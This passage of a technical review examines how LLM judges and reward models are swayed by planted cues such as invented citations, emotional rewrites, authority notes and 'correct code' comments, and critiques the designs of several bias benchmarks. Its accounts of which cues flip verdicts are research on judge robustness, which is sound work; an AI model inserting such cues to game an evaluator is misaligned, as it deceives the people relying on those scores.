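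The most likely explanation is that the judges learned to treat the cue as a sign of a wrong answer, because it appeared mostly on wrong answers in their training examples. They might then mark down good answers that are confident, well formatted or full of references. BSR cannot detect this. A fair test would put the same cues on the better answers.

GPT-4o wrote the training answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash the test rewrites, and the questions come from different datasets, so the improvement does not come simply from a shared generator. Three bias types (claimed majorities, the "wait" phrase and swapped answers) are made the same way for training and testing, but the tests for reward models, whose BSR fell even more sharply, do not include them. The training and test sets cover the same biases, and Zhou and colleagues did not hold any out to check whether the training helps with a bias the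 judge was not trained on.

### Judges that criticise their own verdicts

The October 2026 study by Yin and colleagues provides some evidence on unfamiliar biases. Four of its seven bias types come from the work behind RBD-8B, a model trained to detect those four in another judge's verdicts. The other three are new: invented citations, confident phrasing and professional formatting. For the new types, Llama 3.3 70B added the cue to the wrong answer and made the right one sound casual, hesitant or plain.

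RBD-8B lowered accuracy in 5 of the 9 combinations of judge and new bias. It also did badly on position bias, which it was trained for. With its advice, Gemma 4 kept its verdict in 60% of cases when the answers were swapped, down from 84%.

Self-criticism worked better and helped in nearly every combination. This method prompts the judge to consider whether a named bias influenced its first verdict. The largest gain was on padded answers, where Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 76% to 92%.

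Much of the gain can depend on naming the right bias. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 94.0% to 98.6% on padded answers when the prompt named that bias, but only to 94.8% when the prompt asked about "any systematic bias". On invented citations, the gain was 5.6 points with the specific prompt and 2.0 with the general one. The two prompts worked equally well for order and emotional tone. Yin and colleagues call the general prompt nearly as effective, but that is too generous for padded answers and invented citations, where the specific prompt helped most.

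Self-criticism also works poorly with citations. Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 verdicts wrong in that test. Self-criticism corrected 28 of them, while a warning given in advance corrected 62. In one case, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The critic noted that the paper was fraudulent but found no bias, because it judged the wrong answer more relevant to the question.

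The three new tests have the same weakness as the training experiment, because the cue is always on the wrong answer. Yin and colleagues also do not report accuracy on pairs without a cue, so their results don't show whether a judge told to look out for a bias became worse at ordinary comparisons.

### Do the findings carry over to code?

Code suits this kind of test well because a program's correctness depends on its behaviour. A researcher can rename a variable or add a comment and be certain that the program's correctness has not changed.

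*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tests LLM judges on contest problems in five programming languages. For each language, six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided whether solutions to 200 problems were correct. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, and testing both shows the direction of a bias. A comment reading "correct code" raised the share of correct Python programs that GPT-4o accepted from 85% to 92%, and the share of incorrect ones from 37% to 49%. A comment describing a different task had the opposite effect, with GPT-4o accepting only 61% of the correct programs.

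Replacing variable names with 24 random letters usually made the judges more lenient, which would be surprising in a human reviewer. Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before deciding. This roughly halved the effect of the cues on incorrect programs, but the judge's accuracy on unaltered code fell from 72% to 67%.

*Bias in the Loop* (April 2026) changes only the judge's instructions. It uses 5,352 pairs of answers from CodeJudgeBench, with one answer in each pair known to be correct. The answers are programs, test cases or repairs of faulty programs. A note in the instructions describes both assistants, for example by saying that A's answer is "a refined revision" and B's the original draft. The note describes A and B the same way in both rounds, while the correct answer is A's in one round and B's in the other.

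The table shows how often the judge chose Assistant A on program-writing tasks, calculated from the judge's accuracy in the two rounds. An unbiased judge would choose A half the time.

| What the note says about Assistant A | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chooses A (%) | Qwen3-4B chooses A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 58 | 46 |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92 | 55 |
| Refined revision | 85 | 56 |
| Follows an expert handbook | 77 | 50 |
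| Reasons step by step | 71 | 52 |
| 90% of developers preferred this style | 56 | 43 |
| Extended, highly detailed response | 29 | 39 |

The biases rank in a different order here than they do for ordinary questions. A claimed majority, which swayed most of CoBBLEr's judges, has little effect, and a note saying that an answer is long counts against that answer. Because the notes only describe the answers, the last row shows how the judges react to being told that an answer is long, not how they react to reading a long one.

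Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the judge mentioned earlier that an emotional tone made more consistent, repeated 59% of its verdicts on programs without a note and 86% with the note about tone. The increase comes almost entirely from its preference for A, since a judge that chose A 92% of the time without looking at the code would repeat about 85% of its verdicts (0.92² + 0.08²). Averaged over the two rounds, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was right in only 53% of cases even without a note, so there was little real judgement for the notes to override.

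Qwen3-4B was better at recognising correct code, with an accuracy of about 71%, but it returned a valid verdict for only 44% of prompts. The accuracy figures exclude the other prompts.

The third judge, called only GPT, adds no usable evidence. On the hard programming problems, its accuracy is exactly 20.35 points above Qwen3-4B's without a note and with each of the eleven notes. On the medium problems, the difference is always 17.71 points, except where GPT's accuracy tops out at 97.50. The other two tasks show the same pattern. Separate measurements of two models would not differ by a constant, so something went wrong in producing these results, and they can't support the paper's claim that commercial judges share the weakness. The paper's remaining evidence comes from two very small models. Moon and colleagues provide better evidence that stronger judges are biased on code, though the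 judges they tested are also out of date.

### Other languages

A judge should give a translated pair of answers the same verdict as the original. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Shaojie Yin, 2026) used GPT-4.1 Mini to translate all 419 pairs of the LLMBar benchmark into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. The four judges, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, changed 10.7 to 14.4% of their verdicts after translation. Some of these changes may be due to chance because the prompts were not repeated, though the judges ran at temperature 0. All four judges were most accurate in English, by 2 to 6 points, which chance does not explain. They were also more sensitive to answer order in the mixed texts, where swapping the answers changed 18% of verdicts, compared with 12% in English.

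When Shaojie Yin asked the judges to compare an English answer with its Chinese translation, they called a tie in 82 to 98% of cases and chose Chinese more often in the rest, so the result above is not a preference for English answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) finds that some other judges almost always prefer the English answer to a question in another language, while others almost always prefer the answer in the question's language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) finds that verdicts in European languages tend to agree with English verdicts more than verdicts in other languages do.

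*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) reverses the logic of these tests by making changes that a good judge should react to. Five simple rules make a good answer worse by cutting its last sentences, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, deleting names or repeating sentences. The judge then compares the damaged copy with the original, in both orders. In the terms of Zhou and colleagues, missing the damage is mostly an error of ability, not a bias. Only the repeated sentences resemble a bias test, because they make the worse answer longer.

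The method needs no labelling, so it is easy to apply to languages with few human raters. The rules may not work equally well in every language, though. Deleting capitalised words is one way to remove names, but Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters.

KC tested one judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, on ten original answers per language.

| Language | Accuracy | Same verdict in both orders | Chose the answer with repeated sentences | Reliability |
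|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.815 | 0.630 | 0.075 | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.250 | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 0.770 | 0.640 | 0.175 | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 0.660 | 0.480 | 0.175 | 0.550 |

The reliability score combines the other measures:

R = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × |Δ|) × (1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2v − 1))

Here, consistency is the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders, Δ is the difference in the original answer's win rate between the two orders, and v is the share of verdicts for the answer padded with repeated sentences. For Swahili, Δ is −0.08, so R = (0.396 + 0.192) × 0.936 × 1 = 0.550. The last factor is 1 unless the judge prefers the padded answer more than half the time. Hindi, where the judge chose the padded answer most often, therefore receives no penalty for it and has the highest score.

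The judge is clearly weaker in Swahili, but KC's claim that accuracy understates the gap does not hold. The paper puts Swahili 23 points below Hindi in reliability, but the reliability scores differ by 16.4 points, slightly less than the gap in accuracy. Each padding figure is also based on only 40 verdicts, so the difference between English and Hindi is 3 verdicts versus 10.

BabelJudge also proposes extending the method to records of AI agents, which list the tools an agent called and what they returned. Nine more rules damage these records, for instance by inserting a call to a nonexistent tool, changing a value passed to a tool or cutting the record off halfway. The extension would test something that question-and-answer pairs do not, because an agent's record can read smoothly and still contain a fatal wrong value. KC reports no results for the extension.

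## Does the perturbation change only what it is meant to change?

Every robustness score relies on the assumption that the perturbed prompt differs from the original only in the cue. RR and the excess both count changed verdicts, regardless of the cause. Subtracting random variation doesn't remove the effect of an accidental change, because an error in a rewritten answer is there every time the judge reads it.

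Ye and colleagues built CALM's fact-related set so that they could edit answers without changing their quality. But the better answers in this set are better mainly because of their style, which a rewrite can easily make worse.

### Why templates are safer than rewrites

Fixed templates leave the wording of both answers unchanged, so neither answer can get worse. A template that adds a note is slightly less well controlled than one that swaps the answers, because the note may affect the judge whatever it says, for instance by drawing attention to one assistant.

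When a model rewrites an answer, it can change more than the intended property. Lukassen and colleagues print padded versions of both answers to the question about the price of a pen. The better answer gains phrases such as "interestingly enough" and remains easy to follow. The worse answer was already full of slang, and GPT-4-Turbo added more, including "Stick with me here" and "presto". CALM pads only the worse answer, so its test combines extra length with extra slang. A judge that favors long answers but penalizes slang might keep its verdict, and the test would not detect its preference for length.

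### What CALM's raters checked

Ye and colleagues had five students, some of them PhD students, check a sample of the altered answers. Each student assessed every answer in the sample, and the majority decided whether the intended bias was clearly present with the essential information intact, and whether the change had introduced any other bias. Depending on the type of bias, 98.6 to 100% of the answers passed the first check and 90.2 to 97.4% passed the second.

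The first result is reassuring, but the second means that a small measured effect could come entirely from faulty rewrites. For the type of bias with the highest rate, 9.8% of the altered answers had an unintended bias. If the unintended bias alone changed the verdict in half of those cases, about 5 verdicts in 100 would change, which is the threshold above which Lukassen and colleagues say there is a bias.

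Faulty rewrites alone could not explain a large effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's excess for emotional tone is 38 verdicts in 100, and 28 would remain even if every faulty rewrite changed a verdict. Padding the better answer has an intermediate effect, with an excess of 10 to 19 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 LLM judges. Nobody checked that padding, but if a tenth of it were faulty, the faults could explain anywhere from none to all of the effect, depending on the judge.

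The check was also lenient in two ways. Because the majority decides, an answer passes even if two of the five raters see a problem. If each rater has a 40% chance of noticing a fault, the answer still passes about two times in three. And neither question covers whether the answer became less clear. An angry rewrite that is hard to follow shows the intended bias and no other, so it could pass both questions.

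In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (July 2026), three raters compared each of 500 altered answers with its original. Half of the answers had been altered in length and half in tone. On a scale where 3 means equally good, the average ratings for factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality were all between 2.94 and 3.02. Because a test can fail to find a difference when it has too little data, the study also used an equivalence test, which showed that the averages lie within 0.3 of 3.

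Some rewrites may still have lowered the quality of the answer, even though the average is near 3. About 6% of the ratings for changed length and 5% of those for changed tone put the altered answer's overall quality below the original's. Some of these ratings probably reflect disagreement between raters, but a few percent of damaged answers would matter if the measured effect is small.

### Prompts that change every judge's verdict

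The October 2026 re-run of CALM gives the strongest reason to worry about the rewrites. Lukassen and colleagues fitted a statistical model that splits the chance of a changed verdict into a part for the judge and the test, and a part for the individual prompt. The prompt's share of the remaining variation is

σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

Here σ² is the variance of the prompt effects, and π²/3, about 3.29, is the variance due to chance in this type of model. For the LLM judges of 2026, the share is 42% over eleven tests, which gives a σ of about 1.5. A prompt one standard deviation above the average therefore has nearly five times the average prompt's odds of changing a verdict. For emotional tone alone, the share is 90% and σ is about 5.4, so such a prompt has more than 200 times the average prompt's odds.

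The prompt effects for typed decision models and for LLM judges correlate at 0.95 across all eleven tests and at 0.97 for emotional tone, so the same prompts sway both kinds of judge. Small differences between these correlations mean little, because several of the single-test estimates reached the upper limit of 1.

However, the 90% overstates how much the individual rewrites differ. The tone test pools eight versions of each item (four tones, each applied to either the better or the worse answer), and the model treats all differences between versions as differences between prompts. The median LLM judge changed 44 to 80% of its verdicts, depending on the tone, when the better answer had an emotional tone, but only 1 to 2% when the worse answer did. By a rough calculation from these figures, the tone and its placement would give the prompt a share of about two thirds even if all rewrites of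 the same version were equally effective.

Another result avoids this problem. For each item, Lukassen and colleagues averaged the change in a typed decision model's probability over all versions, then checked whether the same items affected different models. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.57 for emotional tone and only 0.11 for irrelevant facts. Some items therefore make judges more sensitive to tone, whichever model is judging.

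### Hard items or damaged answers?

Lukassen and colleagues offer two explanations. The items may be hard for any model that acts as a judge, in which case the test still measures a weakness of the judges. Alternatively, the rewrites may have changed more than the tone, and some of the changed verdicts are then reasonable reactions to a worse answer.

The 2026 judges rarely went wrong on the original pairs, so the items themselves are not hard, and something about the rewrites must have a strong effect. That could still be the tone itself, if GPT-4-Turbo made some answers much more emotional than others. All judges would then react to the same prompts because they share a dislike of emotional writing.

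*Inside the Unfair Judge* provides weak evidence that a negative tone need not lower an answer's score much. Its rewrites in a negative tone lowered the average score from Llama-3.1-8B by only 0.07 points on a ten-point scale, although its printed example includes the phrases "wretched, damp moss" and "miserable forest". But the model is small and scored one answer at a time. The tone may stand out more in a direct comparison with a calm answer.

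Human ratings of CALM's own items could show whether judges are reacting to the emotional tone of the rewrites or to a loss of clarity. One group of people would rate the original answers and another the rewrites, both for clarity and for how emotional they are, with nobody seeing both versions. If the rewrites that change every judge's verdict are less clear than the other rewrites, lost clarity explains at least part of the effect. If they are just as clear but more emotional, the judges are reacting to tone. Asking people which answer is better would not separate the two explanations, because people may dislike an angry answer too.

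An easier step would be to create rewrites that change the tone but not the clarity, as Lukassen and colleagues suggest. This would still be difficult because angry writing tends to be choppy, as in the angry answer about the two cars.

### A note that should not matter

Lukassen and colleagues used a neutral note that calls an assistant a software engineer as a control for their identity notes. The control note changed about as many verdicts as the identity notes did for each of the six minority groups. The median typed decision model kept 95% of its verdicts with the control note and 94 to 96% with the identity notes, depending on the group. The LLM judges of 2026 showed the same pattern.

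Without the neutral note as a control, some results would look like prejudice. Kev 4B has an excess of 9 verdicts in 100 for identity notes, the only excess among the fifteen judges large enough to count as a bias. But its excess for the neutral note is 5, so more than half of the effect comes from adding a note, and only about 4 verdicts come from the identities. CALM had no such control when Ye and colleagues reported that most judges were especially sensitive to notes about women and refugees.

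The control isn't perfectly neutral either, since "software engineer" may suggest competence, especially on the questions about Python code. Lukassen and colleagues also warn that their result doesn't show the models treat these groups fairly. In real texts, identity tends to show through names, dialect or topic, which the test doesn't cover.

The neutral note is also a useful baseline for the other tests. The table shows the odds that a typed decision model changes its verdict, relative to the odds with the neutral note. The calculation adjusts for differences between models and items, and for how sure the model was of its original verdict.

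| Test | Odds of a changed verdict, relative to the neutral note |
|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 18.3 |
| Citation on the better answer | 6.7 |
| Claimed majority | 4.7 |
| Swapped answers | 4.7 |
| Citation on the worse answer | 3.1 |
| Padding of the better answer | 2.5 |
| Model names | 2.3 |
| Identity note | 1.1 |
| Irrelevant fact | 1.0 |
| Padding of the worse answer | 0.9 |

The last three do not differ significantly from the neutral note. An assistant's love of pasta, for example, changes no more verdicts than its profession. The comparison is less exact for tone and padding, because those tests use the fact-related set, while the neutral note uses the alignment set.

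Tests that rewrite an answer need a neutral rewrite as their baseline, not a note. In a neutral rewrite, the model rephrases the answer without adding a cue. Neither CALM nor the re-run includes this baseline.

### Cues that point both ways

*Inside the Unfair Judge* tests a favourable and an unfavourable version of every cue. For example, a note says that 96% of previous reviewers rated the response as high-quality, or that only 19% did. If a judge follows what the note says, the first version should raise the score and the second should lower it. If both lower it, the judge is probably also reacting to the presence of the note.

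The table shows how the average score from Llama-3.1-8B changed for the four cues that do not alter the answer. The last two columns are calculated from the first two. The average of the two changes estimates the effect of adding any note of this kind, and half their difference estimates the effect of the note's content.

| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version | Effect of any note | Effect of its content |
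|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | −0.46 | −1.56 | −1.01 | 0.55 |
| Author's identity | −0.19 | −0.94 | −0.57 | 0.38 |
| Model name | +0.01 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.20 |
| Claimed revision | +0.77 | −0.57 | +0.10 | 0.67 |

The judge scored an answer lower when told that nearly all reviewers liked it. With only the unfavourable version of the note, the whole drop of 1.56 points would have seemed to come from the low approval rate. For majority opinion, the presence of a note seems to matter more than its content, while for claimed revision nearly all of the effect comes from the content.

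This calculation assumes that the two versions are equally strong, which is doubtful for identity. The favourable note says that an LGBTQ+ advocate provided the answer, and the unfavourable one says that a known extremist did. The second description is much more negative than the first is positive, and a prejudiced judge might mark an answer down for either note. Testing a neutral note would help here too, because it would directly measure the effect of adding a note.

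The study also tried to show that the notes don't affect quality. Raters compared answers with and without notes about reviewers, identity, citations or revision, and their overall ratings were 2.96 to 2.99, again close to 3. But the raters saw both versions of each answer, so they could tell that the wording was nearly or exactly the same. The judge scores one version without seeing the other, and people in that position might also take the note into account.

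### Typos and punctuation

Some perturbations need neither a template nor a model. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (September 2026) adds noise to text with fixed rules that swap letters, use informal spellings or remove punctuation. A program can apply these rules to any text and reproduce the result exactly, and none is meant to change the text's meaning.

The study's judges, however, classify responses rather than rate their quality. Each response answers a question that invites a stereotype, such as which of two tired employees lacked stamina, and the judge labels which person the response supports, or "neither". When each word had a 30% chance of a typo, Gemma-4-12B changed 1.2% of its labels, GPT-5.4 1.7%, Qwen3-8B 4.0% and Llama-3.1-8B 10.7%. The changes were also one-sided. Llama-3.1-8B switched from "neither" to one of the two people 240 times, and the other way twice.

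These numbers don't carry over directly to judges that compare answers. A typo doesn't affect whom a text supports, but it is a small flaw in an answer, so a judge of quality may fairly mark the answer down. The study is still relevant to rewrites, because it shows that changes in spelling and punctuation alone can change a model's label.

Even fixed rules can change more than intended. Only names distinguish the two people in an item, and at full strength the typo rule turned "Debra Reeves" into "Derba Reevea". A judge might then be matching misspelled names instead of assessing the text. In another example, "know" became "now". The paper acknowledges that nobody checked whether people still understood the altered texts in the same way.

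The study also shows that two perturbations with the same nominal strength can change very different amounts of text. At the 30% setting, removing punctuation altered 16% of the words and other tokens, while combining all three kinds of noise altered 47%. CALM has no measure of strength for its tone rewrites, so differences in results between tones may partly reflect how heavily GPT-4-Turbo applied each one.

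### Rewriting an answer twice

Models tend to correct typos when they rewrite a text for some other purpose. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) presents a method to cancel out such side effects when measuring how much a reward model's score depends on a single attribute of an answer, such as its length or tone.

With a single rewrite, a model changes the attribute and the result is compared with the original. Reber and colleagues instead have the model rewrite the text a second time to restore the attribute, and they compare the two rewrites. Both have been through the rewriter, so both should have the same corrected typos and tidy formatting.

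They tested this on film reviews with an attribute that should not matter, whether the review starts with a vowel, and deliberately added typos to the reviews that do. One such review, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", got a score of −7.6 from the reward model. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with "It" left the score at −5.6.

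| Comparison | Calculation | Apparent effect of starting with a vowel |
|---|---|---|
| Original and first rewrite | −7.6 − (−5.6) | −2.0 |
| Second rewrite and first rewrite | −5.6 − (−5.6) | 0 |

The estimate from a single rewrite wrongly attributes the effect of the typos to the vowel. Over the whole dataset, this error grew as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

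The method depends on two assumptions. Let W be the attribute, Z everything that a rewrite leaves alone, and ξ everything that it changes by accident. The first assumption is that the accidental changes don't depend on whether the rewriter is adding the attribute or removing it. The second is that the score is a sum of two separate parts:

R = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ)

Both rewritten versions then have the same R₂ on average, so it disappears from the difference, and only the effect of W remains.

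Reber and colleagues note that their results extend to models that compare two answers. The extension works best for a judge that returns a probability or some other graded preference. A plain choice between A and B does not fit the second assumption, that accidental changes simply add to the effect of the cue, because a corrected typo may change the verdict on a close pair but not on a clear one.

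The first assumption is a bigger problem for CALM's tone test. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original answers in the fact-related set as well as the rewrites, so its general habits are probably present in both. The more worrying side effect is a loss of clarity, which may come with the anger itself. If GPT-4-Turbo rewrote an angry answer calmly, it would probably remove the exclamations and restore the clear sentences. The calm and angry versions would still differ in both clarity and tone, so rewriting twice would not separate their effects.

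## Is a changed verdict a mistake?

Even if a perturbation changes only the cue, using the suites also means assuming that adding the cue doesn't change which verdict is right. Lukassen and colleagues argue that a worse answer is still worse after it gains a fake citation, so an unbiased judge should not change its verdict. That reasoning is sound for some cues but doubtful for others.

### Order, tone and citations

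Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change either text, and coming first is no reason to prefer one. If a judge picks the first answer in both orders, one of its two verdicts must be wrong, unless the answers are equally good.

When an emotional tone changes the verdict, it is harder to say whether the judge made a mistake. CALM instructs the judge to weigh helpfulness, and many users would find an angry answer less helpful. The better answers in the fact-related set are better mainly in style, so one that scolds the user may no longer be better.

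This defence covers helpfulness but not accuracy, because anger doesn't change the facts. Lukassen and colleagues also ran the typed decision models with a separate question for each of the six qualities in CALM's instruction. The table shows the average change in the probability of the answer with the cue.

| Quality | Emotional tone | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.259 | −0.137 |
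| Relevance | −0.259 | −0.135 |
| Accuracy | −0.246 | −0.143 |
| Depth | −0.229 | −0.110 |
| Creativity | −0.144 | −0.122 |
| Level of detail | −0.219 | −0.103 |

The emotional answers' scores fell almost as much for accuracy as for helpfulness. The models seem to form one overall impression and apply it to every quality. Some of the drop in helpfulness may be justified, but the drop in accuracy is a mistake unless the rewrites also damaged the content. The LLM judges did not receive a separate question for each quality, so they may behave differently.

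Marking an answer down for an invented citation is easier to defend, because a made-up source gives the user false information and accuracy is one of the qualities to weigh. Some of the citations are also easy to recognize as fake. The invented Nelson Mandela quotation, for instance, begins by repeating the answer word for word.

But the judges may be reacting to citations in general. The typed decision models kept 65% of their verdicts when the better answer gained a quotation, 76% when it gained a book reference and 78% when it gained a web address. Quotations are the least plausible of the three, so this pattern fits a judge that reacts to implausible sources. The LLM judges of 2026 kept about 60% with both quotations and book references, although an entry such as "Barnett, J. (2017). The Journey of Avian Life" looks ordinary. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that only a test with real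 citations could settle the matter. Marking down invented sources is a bias only if the judge marks down real ones too.

Asking judges for their reasons probably won't show whether a changed verdict is a mistake. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labelled answers as coming from an expert, another human, an LLM or an unknown source. Judges favoured the answers in that order, but their explanations almost never mentioned the labels.

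### Why it matters which answer carries the cue

A judge that penalizes citations looks good on any test that adds them to the worse answer. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer in the 150 pairs of the citation test. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows how often the judge chose the answer without the citation, averaged over having the citation on the better answer and on the worse one. A judge that ignored citations would score 50 in that column, whatever its accuracy.

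| Judge | No citation (%) | Citation on the worse answer (%) | Citation on the better answer (%) | Chose the answer without the citation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median typed decision model | 66 | 81 | 41 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59 | 47 | 65 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 75 | 48 | 64 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59 | 94 | 27 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71 | 90 | 35 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74 | 87 | 35 | 76 |
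| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 89 | 30 | 80 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 88 | 31 | 79 |

Of the fifteen judges, GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest accuracy when the citation is on the worse answer and the lowest when it is on the better one. A benchmark that tested only citations on the worse answer would rank it first for resisting fake authority, although citations affect its verdicts more than those of any other judge. Lukassen and colleagues stress that the gain in accuracy should not count in the judge's favour, because the judge did not get better at recognising quality.

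How badly a one-sided test misleads depends on the metric. If a judge penalizes the cue, JudgeBiasBench's score misses the effect, whereas the excess captures some of it because it counts changes in both directions. But penalizing the worse answer can change a verdict only if the judge had originally chosen that answer, so apart from random variation, the effect can't exceed the judge's original error rate.

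For the median typed decision model, that limit is 34 verdicts in 100 on the citation test. On CALM's padding test, the 2026 LLM judges were wrong on only 2 to 6% of the original pairs, so a penalty for padding could change very few verdicts. Their low excess on that test is therefore almost no evidence that padding doesn't affect them.

Lukassen and colleagues recommend putting each cue where it can do harm, or on both answers. That fixes the measurement but doesn't settle which verdict is right. If adding an invented source makes an answer worse, the answer labeled better may no longer be the better one, in which case an accuracy of 41% overstates the number of mistakes.

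### Close calls

The probabilities of the typed decision models showed that most cues mainly change verdicts the judge was unsure of. Excluding emotional tone and citations on the better answer, three in five changes came from the roughly one quarter of verdicts with a probability below 0.7. If two answers are about equally good, neither verdict is wrong, so a change from one to the other is hardly a mistake.

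Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, go further and argue that the usual consistency measures give close pairs too much weight. They use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise verdicts into a ranking. Each text i has a strength θᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

Pr(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by |Δ|, where Δ = θᵢ − θⱼ. At Δ = 0.1, the stronger text should win 52% of the time, so the opposite verdict is nearly as likely and gives little information about the judge. At Δ = 3, it should win 95% of the time, so the opposite verdict is strong evidence of an error. A flip rate counts a changed verdict the same in both cases.

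They tested this with six small judges on two sets of 200 texts that people had already rated, one of school reading passages and one of student essays. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The table shows results for four of the judges on the reading passages, with the pairs grouped by how far apart teachers had ranked the two texts. The last column is the correlation between the judge's ranking and the teachers'.

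| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, all pairs (%) | Closest quarter (%) | Farthest quarter (%) | Correlation with the teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78 | 72 | 90 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80 | 66 | 96 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 57 | 96 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22 | 9 | 46 | 0.68 |

Gemma-3-4B contradicted itself on 78% of pairs, always by choosing whichever text came first, but it ranked the passages about as well as GPT-5.4-nano. Across all judges and both sets, ranking quality had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the farthest pairs, but only 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs. These correlations are based on just twelve data points.

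The result depends on showing every pair in both orders, because two contradictory verdicts then cancel out to a tie. A team that used Gemma-3-4B to judge each pair only once would get verdicts that mostly reflect position. The argument also works better for random changes than for changes caused by a cue. If one model cites sources in every answer and its rival never does, a judge that marks down citations will decide all their close calls against the first model, and averaging over more questions won't help. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more when a leaderboard compares models of similar strength. Lukassen and colleagues add that every change counts when a single verdict decides something, such as whether to filter out a text or how much reward to give in training.

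People also find some items harder than others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that when models classified texts, rewording the prompt generally changed their labels more often on texts where three human coders had disagreed. The strength of this relationship varied between models, and for some it was reversed, so changed labels are only a rough guide to which items are ambiguous.

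### Forced choices and doubtful labels

CALM has a tie option, but it is off by default, so the judge must pick A or B even when it would rate them equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models scored each answer in pairs of strong answers separately. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, but the same models often picked a winner when they compared the answers directly. When a judge has to choose between answers it rates about equally, a cue can easily decide the verdict.

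A typed decision model is undecided when it gives both answers a probability of 0.5. Of 15,195 requests, Tev1 4B did so in 414, D1 in 251 and Solar Decide in 117. The interface still returns a choice, which for these three models is always the first answer. A user who reads only the choice would see a preference for the first position where there was none. Lukassen and colleagues leave these replies out, which slightly understates the bias of Tev1 4B and D1, because a cue can also push a clear verdict to exactly 50/50.

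Adding a tie option is only a partial solution. In CoBBLEr's trial, Vicuna called nearly every pair a tie. A suite would also have to decide whether a change from A to a tie counts as a full change or half a change. Probabilities avoid both problems, but most LLM judges return only text.

The labels cause a related difficulty, because a rejected answer in the alignment set may be as good as the preferred one. Of the five datasets, the one that pairs answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, which are close in ability, had the most changed verdicts. In another, each pair consists of tested Python code and code written by an open model, and the odds of a change were 0.4 times as high, even after adjusting for how sure the judge had been.

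Doubtful labels could make a judge look less accurate than it is. If a share t of the pairs are true ties and a judge is right on all the others, its expected accuracy is 1 − t/2, because it matches the label on half of the ties. The 2026 LLM judges matched 72 to 80% of the labels, which would follow from a t of 40 to 56%. The real share of ties must be lower, since the judges surely make some errors on the other pairs. Still, part of what looks like inaccuracy on this set is probably reasonable disagreement.

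### Do people react in the same way?

One way to decide whether a reaction is reasonable is to check whether people share it. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen et al., 2024) tested human and model judges on the same kinds of altered answers. According to Lukassen and colleagues' summary, fake references and rich formatting swayed both. Huang and colleagues later ran four small open models on that study's data. The answer with the false reference won 50 to 81% of the time, depending on the model. It won only 3% of the time when Huang and colleagues' judging programs decided, because those programs give no credit for citations.

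Citations also raise readers' trust in a chatbot's answers. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 participants ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers. Participants saw no citations, one or five, either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, and those who checked tended to trust the answer less.

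These participants rated single answers, so the study doesn't show which of two answers they would have chosen. But it suggests that most of the LLM judges in the 2026 re-run react to invented sources in the opposite way to ordinary readers. They behave more like the few readers who checked them.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared human and model judges on deliberately flawed answers. GPT-4 wrote twelve versions of its answer to each of 40 everyday questions. The versions varied in length and contained planted factual or language errors. Crowd workers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared every pair of versions in both orders, and 20 experts with at least a master's degree compared a sample of 200 pairs. The table shows Elo ratings, which start at 1,000 and rise with each win.

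| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct facts, poor grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

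The crowd workers rated long answers with major falsehoods above short correct ones. GPT-4 did not make that mistake, but it rated answers with poor grammar below answers with major falsehoods, while the experts were much more forgiving of grammar. The crowd workers and experts both called ties more often than the models did. The experts tended to prefer the second answer, and the models the first.

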